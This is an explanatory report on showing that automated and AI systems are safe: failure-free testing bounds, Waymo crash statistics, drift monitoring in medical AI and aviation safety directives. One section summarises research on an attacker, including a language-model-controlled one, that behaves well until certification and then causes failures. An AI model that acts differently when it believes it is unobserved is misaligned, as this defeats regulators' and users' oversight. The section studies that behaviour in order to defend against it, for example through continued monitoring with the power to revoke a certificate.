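Aviation has a stricter target than road traffic. A function as critical as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing this takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. Flying nonstop, one aircraft would need 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand aircraft would need 342 years.

Some systems need "ultra-high reliability", meaning reliability so high that no feasible amount of failure-free testing can establish it on its own. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, reached this conclusion in 1993, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

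A record without failures proves little about how safe a system is. For someone who starts out regarding all failure rates as equally likely, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Ten years without a failure would therefore give only an even chance of another ten, which is far from showing that the system fails no more than once in a billion hours.

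### Counting what was known beforehand

The usual reply is that designers add safety systems to a car and test them before it goes on the road, and this evidence should count. In Bayesian inference, the analyst starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But a complete prior contains far more detail than anyone knows, so the analyst has to invent some of it. When there are few or no failures, the invented details can determine the result.

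Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The regulator states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". The method then searches all the priors that agree with this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If there have been no failures, that prior puts the whole probability θ of a good system at ε, the worst rate that still counts as good. It puts the rest just above p, the limit that the regulator wants to rule out. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is below p is

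θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a delivery robot fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000. The robot's engineers aimed for one in 100,000, and the regulator is 80% confident that they succeeded. The odds that the robot meets that target start at 4 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each trip without a failure raises the odds by about 0.1%, so the robot needs about 1,570 such trips, roughly half the 3,000 that the zero-failure bound requires. This number can depend heavily on the regulator's initial confidence. It is about 5,200 if the regulator starts at 10%, about 2,970 at 50%, and zero at 95%.

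Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem, using a car designed to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. They found that a regulator who was 90% confident before any driving that the design had met this goal would need 69 million miles without a death, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. By the same formula, a regulator who was 50% confident would need 273 million, so Kalra and Paddock's figure is about right for someone who thinks the design is as likely to have met the goal as to have missed it.

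Under this method, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Once a death has occurred, the least favourable prior puts all the good systems at that rate, where a death is almost impossible. This prior is extremely conservative, and a regulator with good grounds for excluding it could reasonably do so.

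The argument therefore depends on what justifies the prior. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that anyone can justify a strong prior for machine learning. Engineers sometimes argue that a conventional program may contain no faults, but failures in neural networks are too easy to find for that argument to work. Zhao and colleagues would base the prior on something simpler, such as a separate safety system that stops the car and uses no machine learning. Engineers can verify such a system by ordinary methods, and past systems verified the same way give some idea of how often the verification is right.

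That seems a sensible basis, but it covers only the accidents that stopping the car would prevent. The manufacturer also has an interest in a high prior, since raising it from 50% to 90% cuts the required driving by about 200 million miles. A regulator should therefore set the prior itself and also publish the result for a lower one. However many miles the car drives, the method can't support a failure rate below the design goal, ε, even if that goal is modest.

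### A proposed certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026) propose a statistical certificate for AI systems in *Bounding the Black Box*. A public authority sets the acceptable failure probability (their example is aviation's 10⁻⁹) and the disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than the acceptable probability.

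The sampling tools are called RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many disturbed copies of an image that the system classifies correctly and estimates how often such a disturbance would cause an error. gRoMA averages these estimates over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average. By this inequality, the probability that the average of any n independent values between 0 and 1 falls short of the true mean by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).

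To certify a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ with Hoeffding's inequality, the developer can allow a margin t of at most 10⁻⁹ between the observed and true rates. At 99% confidence, this requires ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take 73,000 years at a million samples per second. The zero-failure bound requires ln(100)/10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 × 10⁹ samples, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more samples because it allows for results that vary widely, whereas a system that almost never fails gives nearly the same result every time.

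Neither number appears in the paper. Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not do the calculation. They warn that the inequality is conservative and could force developers to abandon models that are safe enough. Their case study of an automatic braking system describes the steps but reports no sample size or measured failure rate, so it does not show that a real braking system could earn the certificate.

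A developer could use the zero-failure bound instead by drawing a random image, applying one random disturbance and recording whether the system classifies it correctly. Other problems would remain. Levy and Perl sample only images that the system classifies correctly before any disturbance, so a pedestrian it misses on a clear day does not count as a failure. They also compare a target per hour with a probability per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If one misread image could cause a failure, the system could make only about one error in 100 trillion images and still meet the target.

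RoMA's limited accuracy is a further obstacle. In a check on text with typing errors, its estimates were off by up to 0.17 percentage points. Levy and Perl consider this highly accurate, and for many purposes it is, but an error that large is 1.7 million times the failure rate they want to certify. The more useful part of their proposal is that a public authority must state the acceptable failure rate before anyone measures it.

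### Waymo's 271 million miles

Road injuries are common enough for field data to support definite conclusions. Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its robotaxis with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is 38 times the mileage in the earlier study that Lin and colleagues discussed.

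| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Waymo shows its intervals only as bars on graphs. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, assuming the benchmark is exact. The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

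The benchmark comes from police records of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo weights it toward the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injuries, because an estimated 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. For both its own cars and human drivers, Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human-driven cars is one crash but involves two vehicles, so counting vehicles gives a higher rate. Nationally, human drivers had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022.

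In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, used another method to check an earlier part of the record. They started with 1,692 federal crash reports on driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's cars without a driver had 64 such crashes, including doubtful cases, over about 50 million miles. That rate, 1.28 per million miles, was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

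Both studies find a reduction in crashes, and the independent one reaches a similar figure for injuries. They differ more on San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark of 6.71 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' benchmark is only 1.27, partly because it covers the whole urban area and does not add unreported crashes. Measured against that benchmark, Waymo's own rate is only 47% lower. This comparison is biased against Waymo, whose count includes injuries too slight for most people to report, but it shows that the estimated reduction depends heavily on the benchmark.

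Some of the reduction in injuries comes from Waymo cars driving empty. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to injure. Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction, because airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries, and Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the average human driver is a poor standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues also say that having a lower crash rate than humans does not make a car "safe". Waymo cites a comparison with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, which should be a harder standard. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims. They can't be compared with sober, attentive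 drivers only, because no one has the mileage figures for those drivers.

Streetsblog also points out that crash counts leave out incidents in which robotaxis pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. A regulator needs separate records of these, since such behaviour can be dangerous for years before it shows up in the injury figures. Empty robotaxis add traffic as well, but at a fifth of the human injury rate, a robotaxi would have to drive five miles for every human mile it replaced to be involved in as many injury crashes.

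### Which claims the mileage supports

The data strongly support the claim that Waymo's fleet has had fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on the same kinds of streets in these cities. They also support the claim that it has had fewer serious-injury crashes, although the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the organization's president made a similarly limited claim, calling the cars safer "on a limited scale".

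Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but their figure assumes no deaths and uses a national average that includes freeways. Teoh and colleagues' data give a better benchmark. On comparable streets, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's cars had been in no more than one, the company could claim a lower rate than human drivers with over 95% confidence. With two, confidence would be 94%, and with three, 85%.

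Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but any should be among the roughly three crashes in the last row of the table. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

Smaller groups of crashes are also hard to judge. Teoh and colleagues found 19% more crashes with cyclists for automated cars than for human drivers, but this was based on only three crashes, with an interval from 62% fewer to 269% more. Waymo's newer data show nine injury crashes with cyclists, where the benchmark predicts 65. Waymo's mileage can't show whether other companies' cars are safe.

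### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, that neither the system nor its surroundings change, and that every failure gets reported. Real operation violates each assumption to some degree. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list by one of Zhao's co-authors, defends the calculations as a check on overconfidence, because evidence too weak to support a claim under ideal assumptions is also too weak in practice.

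As in the conformance tests, records are not independent when many of them come from the same few users. Suppose 100 people wear an artificial pancreas for 300 nights each, and none of them has dangerously low blood sugar. Those 30,000 nights seem to show that such lows happen on fewer than one night in 10,000. But if the device is dangerous only for people with an unusual metabolism, the relevant sample size is the number of people, and 100 people without a problem show only that fewer than 3% of users are affected. Testing the same 100 people for another year would hardly lower that figure.

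Failures can also come in runs, for example when heavy rain causes errors across a whole fleet. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to trials whose results may be correlated. Under this method, more failures increase the amount of testing required, and consecutive failures increase it further.

Software rarely stays the same for long enough to show that it is safe. Waymo combines the miles of all its releases, on the grounds that splitting them would leave too little data for each. That is reasonable for judging the service's past record, but the newest release may be better or worse than the average. To show that it meets the benchmark of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, one release would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. At 5 million miles a week, the company would have to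 keep the software unchanged for about half a year. A death would make this even harder because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the manufacturer would probably redesign the system, and the old data might no longer apply.

Conditions change when a service expands. Waymo's cities get little or no snow, and its comparison excludes freeways. Evidence from one setting may help show that a system is safe in another, but perhaps only a little. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replaced only about 120 in the new one.

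If only a share r of failures gets reported, the number of trials without a report needed for the zero-failure bound rises to ln(1/a)/(rp). If a tenth are reported, which is about the estimate for serious drug reactions, a regulator needs ten times as much operation. For robotaxis, underreporting mostly affects the data on human drivers, because US law makes companies report even crashes that ordinary drivers would ignore. In June 2025, the federal regulator raised the damage threshold for these company reports, so counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted parts of nearly all the crash descriptions and had redacted some completely.

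### An adversary that waits for the certificate

A clean record means little if something behaves well only until the regulator stops looking. Singh (2026) works out the consequences in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. The paper considers an attacker who can interfere with a robot or an AI agent, for instance by altering the messages it receives. The main result holds under these conditions:

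- While the attacker holds back, everything that the evaluator sees has the same statistical pattern as in an unattacked system.
- The attacker can tell when the evaluator has issued the certificate.
- The attacker still has access afterwards.
- The evaluator cannot revoke the certificate and does not inspect later operation.

Intuitively, the attacker's best plan is then to do nothing until certification and attack from then on. Let S₀ be the trial at which an unattacked system would receive its certificate, n the total number of trials, and v the probability of a harmful event on each attacked trial. The expected number of harmful events after certification is v · E[(n − S₀)₊], where the plus sign means negative values count as zero.

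Later certification reduces this number only if the total stays fixed, but certificates usually allow a period of use that a longer test does not shorten. Suppose a certificate permits 1,000 uninspected tasks, the evaluator certifies 95% of unattacked systems, and the attack raises the failure rate from 1% to 50%. Before certification, the attacked system produces the same evidence as an unattacked one, so it also passes 95% of the time. The attacker then causes an expected 1,000 × 0.49 × 0.95, or about 466, extra failures, however many trials the evaluator ran.

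Put this way, the result is almost obvious, and Volkswagen's software had already demonstrated the idea in practice. The result is useful to a regulator for its list of conditions, because an attacker is no longer guaranteed to succeed if any of them is broken.

Singh also tested whether such attacks work. In a simulation with cooperating robots, the attacked planner ordered them too close together in 34 of 36 episodes after certification. The evaluator had certified the system after three clean trials because the test ruled out only failure rates of 88% or more. This result therefore shows that the attack is possible, but not that it defeats a demanding test. A banking simulation gave better evidence. Starting from 48 identical test histories, an active attacker caused security violations in 96 of 192 later tasks, while there were none in 191 tasks without an attack.

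In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack. It was not told when certification took place and received only unreliable hints about whether an assessment was still under way. Its average estimate of the probability that certification had already taken place was 0.07 before the event and 0.74 after it. The model caused 2.07 violations per run with these hints, compared with 1.41 with meaningless ones. The difference in violations is less certain, because it could be zero if the runs without a clear outcome are counted in the least favourable way. Still, keeping the certification date secret looks like weak protection.

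Continued monitoring with the power to revoke a system's permission to operate works better. Singh's monitor compares the failures so far with an accepted rate and permanently stops the system when there is strong enough evidence that the rate is higher. Against an attacker who knew the rule and could see the monitor's current reading, the monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks. Part of this reduction came from stopping early, after an average of 12.21 completed tasks, but violations per completed task also fell, from 0.50 to 0.31. The monitor raised no alarm in 48 runs without an attack.

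The monitor also has a proven limit on the extra failures an attacker can cause before it is stopped. For an accepted rate of 20% and a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, the limit is about 22 extra failures in 100 tasks and 258 in 10,000, so it falls from 22% of tasks to under 3%. The formula is useless for rare events. For an accepted rate of one in 100 million, it gives a limit of 59 million extra failures in 275 million trials. The monitor would probably allow far fewer, but where one failure can kill, even a prompt alarm may come too late.

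## How can a regulator tell that a deployed system has become less safe?

A system can also get worse without an attack or a change to its software. A program that reads chest X-rays may work well until the hospital buys a new scanner or a new illness spreads. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that such a decline can go unnoticed for months. The program has no written rules to check it against, so the regulator has to monitor its results. Most experience with this kind of monitoring comes from medicine.

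### Which changes harm patients?

Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift in medical data. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone, and concept drift is a change in what the same input means. Label shift is a change in how often each right answer occurs. For example, flu becomes more common every winter, but a patient with flu looks the same as before.

A shift may be harmless. A new scanner may make every X-ray slightly brighter without causing any errors, and a regulator who investigated every such change would waste a lot of time.

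Even a change in performance can be hard to interpret. Suppose a program detects 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of patients without pneumonia. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, two thirds of its alarms are correct. If only 2% have it in summer, about a quarter of its alarms are correct. Yet the program is as accurate as before both for patients with pneumonia and for those without it, and its overall error rate falls slightly, from 5.5% to 5.1%. The regulator should therefore choose the performance measure before looking at the data.

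Harm can also rise while the program's performance stays the same. Suppose the program is wrong on 4% of scans and a radiologist catches three quarters of the errors, so that 1% of scans lead to a wrong diagnosis. If the radiologist comes to trust the program and catches only a quarter of the errors, wrong diagnoses triple to 3% of scans. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a similar concern from the president of ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on patient safety. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray, but it won't know how often clinicians catch serious errors unless it audits them.

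### Testing for a change

Dolin and colleagues propose separate statistical tests for a shift in the data and for a loss of performance. They want the tests to be "statistically valid", with known rates of false alarms and missed changes, and to need few labels. A label is the right answer for a case, such as a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy.

A regulator can test whether a program's accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerated amount from its level before deployment, and whether it is now below a required minimum. A program whose accuracy drops from 97% to 94% fails the first test if the tolerance is two percentage points, but passes the second if the minimum is 90%. The regulator needs both results to know whether something has changed and whether the program still meets the standard.

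Testing for a shift in the inputs is easy because it needs no labels. But a hospital that ran only this test would miss concept drift, in which the correct outputs change while the inputs look the same. It would be safer to label a small random sample of cases continuously, even when the inputs haven't shifted.

Both performance tests assume that the program is fine unless the data show otherwise, so a manufacturer with little data will usually pass. With 50 labelled cases, a test that allows at most 5% false alarms would miss a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% about 86% of the time. A regulator could instead require the manufacturer to show that the error rate is below the limit, as the zero-failure bound does.

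The average error rate can also stay stable while a minority of patients are harmed. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1.8% for 90% of patients and doubles to 4% for the other 10%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.02%. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether the pattern of correct and incorrect predictions across patient characteristics has changed, which can reveal a cluster of new errors even if the average is stable. They consider identifying the affected patients and detecting gradual decline from limited data to be open problems.

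The position paper argues for hypothesis tests but does not try them out in a hospital. It also considers alternatives. A program that keeps learning can adapt to drift quickly, but it needs frequent labels and leaves the regulator with no fixed version to examine. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change happened, but it depends on priors that hospitals rarely have. Hypothesis tests seem better for a regulator because it can agree on the error rates with the manufacturer in advance. However, if a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is run every month on a program that has not changed, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

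### The CUSUM chart

Sequential methods allow repeated checking. A common one is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which engineers developed for quality control in factories. Dolin and colleagues mention research that used it to track changes in the inputs to medical AI, but it can also track errors directly.

Suppose a program had an error rate of 2% when it was approved, and the regulator wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. The chart keeps a running score. After each labelled case, the analyst adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 4% than at 2%:

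- if the program was wrong, ln(0.04/0.02) = +0.693
- if the program was right, ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206

If the score would fall below zero, the analyst sets it to zero. If it reaches a threshold, here 5, the chart raises an alarm.

One error raises the score by as much as 34 correct answers lower it. At an error rate of 2%, the score tends to fall, by an average of 0.0063 per case. At 4%, it tends to rise:

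0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.0079 per case.

Dividing 5 by 0.0079 gives roughly 630 labelled cases between the change and the alarm. In that time the program makes about 25 errors, compared with the normal 13 or so. The true average wait is shorter, about 530 cases, because the score cannot go below zero.

Without that floor, a long good record would delay the alarm. After 10,000 cases at 2%, the score would be about −63, and it would take about 8,000 cases at 4% just to bring it back to zero.

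Even if the error rate stays at 2%, chance will eventually push the score to 5. By a standard approximation, this happens about once in 28,000 cases. Lowering the threshold to 3 cuts the average wait after a real change from 530 cases to about 290, but false alarms then come every 3,300 cases. The right threshold depends on how much a missed change would harm patients and how much a false alarm would burden the hospital.

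Smaller increases also take more cases to detect. With the threshold at 5, the same chart would detect a jump to 10% after about 100 cases and a rise to 3% after about 1,500.

### Late, missing and misleading labels

A hospital that confirms five diagnoses a day needs about four months to collect 630 labels. If each confirmation takes three months because it depends on a follow-up scan, the alarm comes after about seven months, and the program continues to read every patient's scans in the meantime.

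Dolin and colleagues discuss two ways to speed this up. Analysts can use a substitute for the true label, such as a billing code or a laboratory result. But substitutes are noisy and can themselves drift, so a new billing rule might look like a drop in accuracy. Analysts can also label the cases about which the program is least certain. This helps to find problems, but errors are more likely in these cases, so a chart designed for a 2% error rate would soon raise a false alarm unless the analyst corrected for the selection.

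Missing labels are a bigger problem when the program itself determines which cases get labeled. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 screened patients have cancer, and a program that used to find 90 of them now finds 70. If doctors take biopsies only from patients whom the program flags, the records show confirmed cancers falling from 90 to 70 but no missed cancers in either period. The same records could mean that fewer people had cancer. A radiologist could look for missed cancers by re-reading a random sample of the scans that the program cleared. However, with 30 missed cancers among nearly 10,000 scans, the sample would need about 1,000 scans to have a 95% chance of including even one.

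A program can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital uses one to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 60 of every 100 patients it flags would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors give the flagged patients antibiotics and prevent half of those cases, only 30 of the 100 develop sepsis, and the warnings look half as accurate as they are. If doctors later ignored the warnings, more patients would develop sepsis and the program would look more accurate.

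To resolve this, the analyst needs a record of who received treatment and when. Dolin and colleagues also recommend tracking treatment patterns and patients' outcomes alongside accuracy. Withholding warnings for a random group of patients would provide the clearest evidence, but a hospital could hardly justify that once its doctors believed the warnings saved lives.

### Many hospitals at once

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same program, and each keeps a CUSUM chart with 5,000 labelled cases a year. Even if nothing has changed, the regulator can expect about 35 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8.6 would reduce that to about one, but detecting a real problem at a hospital would then take nearly 1,000 cases instead of 530. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false, which suits a regulator who can investigate a few false alarms but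 not dozens.

Pooling the data helps if the error rate changes at all the hospitals at once, for instance after a software update. Together they produce about 2,700 labelled cases a day, so a single chart would probably detect a doubling of the error rate within a day. But if the rate doubled at only one hospital, the pooled rate would rise from 2% to 2.01%, which is too small a change to notice. The regulator therefore needs a pooled chart as well as one for each hospital.

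### What adverse-event reports can show

Regulators rarely have labelled cases, so they rely mainly on reports of harm. US law requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. The FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

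Analysts search such databases for kinds of event that make up an unusually large share of a device's reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. The table shows this analysis for the Dario blood glucose monitor, which works with a smartphone app, using Babic and colleagues' counts.

| | Injury reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario glucose monitor | a = 42 | b = 233 | 275 |
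| All other AI devices | c = 42 | d = 626 | 668 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 15.3% / 6.3% ≈ 2.4.

The reporting odds ratio, ad/(bc), is 2.7, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 4.2. A common rule of thumb in drug surveillance is to look into a PRR of at least 2 based on three or more reports, so this would count as a signal.

But the signal depends heavily on one laboratory machine in the comparison group, which identifies microbes. This machine accounts for 319 of the group's 668 reports but only three of the injuries. Without it, the PRR drops to 1.4 and the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.9 to 2.3, so chance could explain the difference.

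The contents of the reports weaken the signal further. Babic and colleagues found that many of the monitor's malfunction reports described mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. The only two deaths in the dataset were also reported for this monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. Babic and colleagues stress that the counts do not show that the product is bad, since its manufacturer may be more diligent about reporting.

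A reporting ratio also can't replace a rate. The table doesn't record how often people used the monitor, so it would look the same after ten thousand uses or ten million. Under-reporting doesn't affect the ratio if it reduces reports of every kind of event by the same proportion, but it distorts the ratio if users report injuries and ignore minor faults. The most serious weakness for a regulator who wants to detect deterioration is that the ratio can't reveal a general decline, because every share would stay the same if injuries and all other problems doubled together.

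The reports are often incomplete. None of the 943 includes the location of the event, and 32% lack its date, compared with 22% of reports for medical devices in general. Without a date, an analyst cannot tell whether an event came before or after an update.

Some failures never appear in a report on a single patient. If a program estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate was not necessarily wrong. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the estimate is clearly wrong. Babic and colleagues note that the FDA's system has no way to report drift. They propose that manufacturers report every three months on changes to their training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. They accept that such reports would miss changes the manufacturer had not noticed.

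### Do the reports give warning?

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked how well public safety data match recalls. They searched for 903 AI devices authorised in the US in MAUDE and in the safety notices published in 18 European countries. EU law requires manufacturers to issue these notices to announce corrective action.

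Of the 77 devices that appeared in at least one source, 21 (27%) were recalled, compared with 22 (2.7%) of the other 826. The sources therefore contain useful information, but about half of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither. The search may have missed some reports filed under different names. The study also counted reports whether or not they came before the recall, and a safety notice may only announce the same corrective action as the recall. The figures therefore do not show how often the data would have given early warning.

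Devices with reported problems in how people used them had about 3.3 times the recall rate of other devices, though the 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7. If that link is real, a regulator who monitored only the software would miss an important source of safety problems.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse events, a lower share than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or their errors may be harder to notice. A survey of 124 US health-care safety and quality leaders, described in AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*, gives some support to the second explanation. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said that an AI error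 had reached or affected a patient. The survey is small and cannot give an error rate, but it suggests that many errors never reach the FDA.

Regulators often lack a baseline as well. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials. Without good evidence of how patients fared when a device was first used, a regulator will struggle to show that they are doing worse now.

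### What regulators ask of manufacturers

Dolin and colleagues state that 9% of FDA-registered AI tools have a surveillance plan. The review they cite examined public FDA documents on 692 AI devices and found that the documents for 62 of them (9.0%) included a prospective study for post-market surveillance. A manufacturer may monitor its device without mentioning it in these documents, and a planned study may never produce useful results. The figure therefore measures what manufacturers and the FDA disclose, and the share of devices that anyone monitors is unknown.

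The FDA's general binding rules mostly concern complaints and incident reports. Its January 2025 draft guidance goes further, saying that manufacturers generally "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). But FDA guidance is not binding, and this document was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months, along with drafting guidance on generative AI. The FDA (2026) had already asked for public comments in August on how to monitor generative AI devices after approval. Manufacturers can agree some updates with the FDA in advance, which makes it more important to check performance after each one.

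RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that when the FDA asked which measures and warning triggers it should use for AI devices, industry groups replied that its existing quality rules were enough. Those rules already cover complaints, user feedback and surveillance. But complaints are a poor way to detect drift, because a doctor who sees one wrong result cannot tell that the error rate has doubled.

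A stronger objection, from Coleman (2025) in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, is that hospitals will not carry out monitoring that takes too much staff time. Coleman would limit AI-specific surveillance to devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Concentrating on serious harm makes sense because labels are expensive. Predictability is a less reliable guide, since a program that always gives the same answer for the same scan can still perform worse when the scans change.

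EU law requires more. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, and a deterioration in a device's performance counts as an incident. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in incidents, even if none is serious, when it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. They must also state in the plan how they will detect such an increase. This comes close to requiring a chart like CUSUM, although manufacturers choose the method and could choose a weak one. The AI Act's monitoring duties will matter little for medical devices before August 2028.

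In June 2025, Great Britain introduced similar surveillance rules, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Harvey says that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey expects patients to benefit only if governments enforce and pay for the monitoring.

The US has taken a small step towards collecting better data. In November 2026 ECRI's president said that the FDA had contracted the organisation to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals, and ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part and had given no timetable. If those hospitals record confirmed diagnoses and how many times they use each device, the FDA could calculate the error rates that it cannot get from MAUDE.

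## How do regulators turn field data into binding orders?

Measuring error rates protects people only if someone acts on the results. Aircraft and road vehicle regulators have decades of practice at this. They start from a signal, such as a crash or a video, investigate it, estimate the risk, order a remedy and check whether it worked. In the cases below, investigators mostly started within weeks, but regulators had more trouble estimating the risk and checking the remedy.

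### Airworthiness directives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or part and expects the same condition in others of that design. The directive lists the affected models, the work operators must do and the deadline, which may be in days, flying hours or flights. For example, it might require airlines to inspect a bracket within 500 flights and replace it if they find a crack. An airline can fix the problem another way if the FAA approves its proposal.

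The FAA normally publishes a draft directive and invites comments, which takes months. If the danger is urgent, it can skip this step and issue an emergency directive, which binds operators as soon as they receive it.

An aircraft that has not complied with a safety order by the deadline cannot legally fly. A US car recall is weaker, because the manufacturer must offer a free remedy but a private owner can ignore it and keep driving. This difference matters less for robotaxis, since the company usually owns the cars and can update them all itself.

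### What went wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the flight-control software of the 737 MAX, followed fixed rules and had not learned from data. The case is still instructive because, before the second crash, the FAA had field data, a risk estimate and the power to ground the aircraft.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added MCAS to compensate. If a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. If the pilot corrected this with the electric trim switches and the sensor reading was still too high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

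The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One sensor was reading about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, which the crew survived with an extra pilot's help.

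### The first directive

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, giving airlines three days to add a procedure to the flight manual. If the stabiliser kept moving by itself, pilots were to switch off the autopilot, correct the plane's pitch with the control column and electric trim, and flip two switches that disconnected the trim motor. They could then turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The FAA warned in the directive that one false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down movements, but it did not name MCAS.

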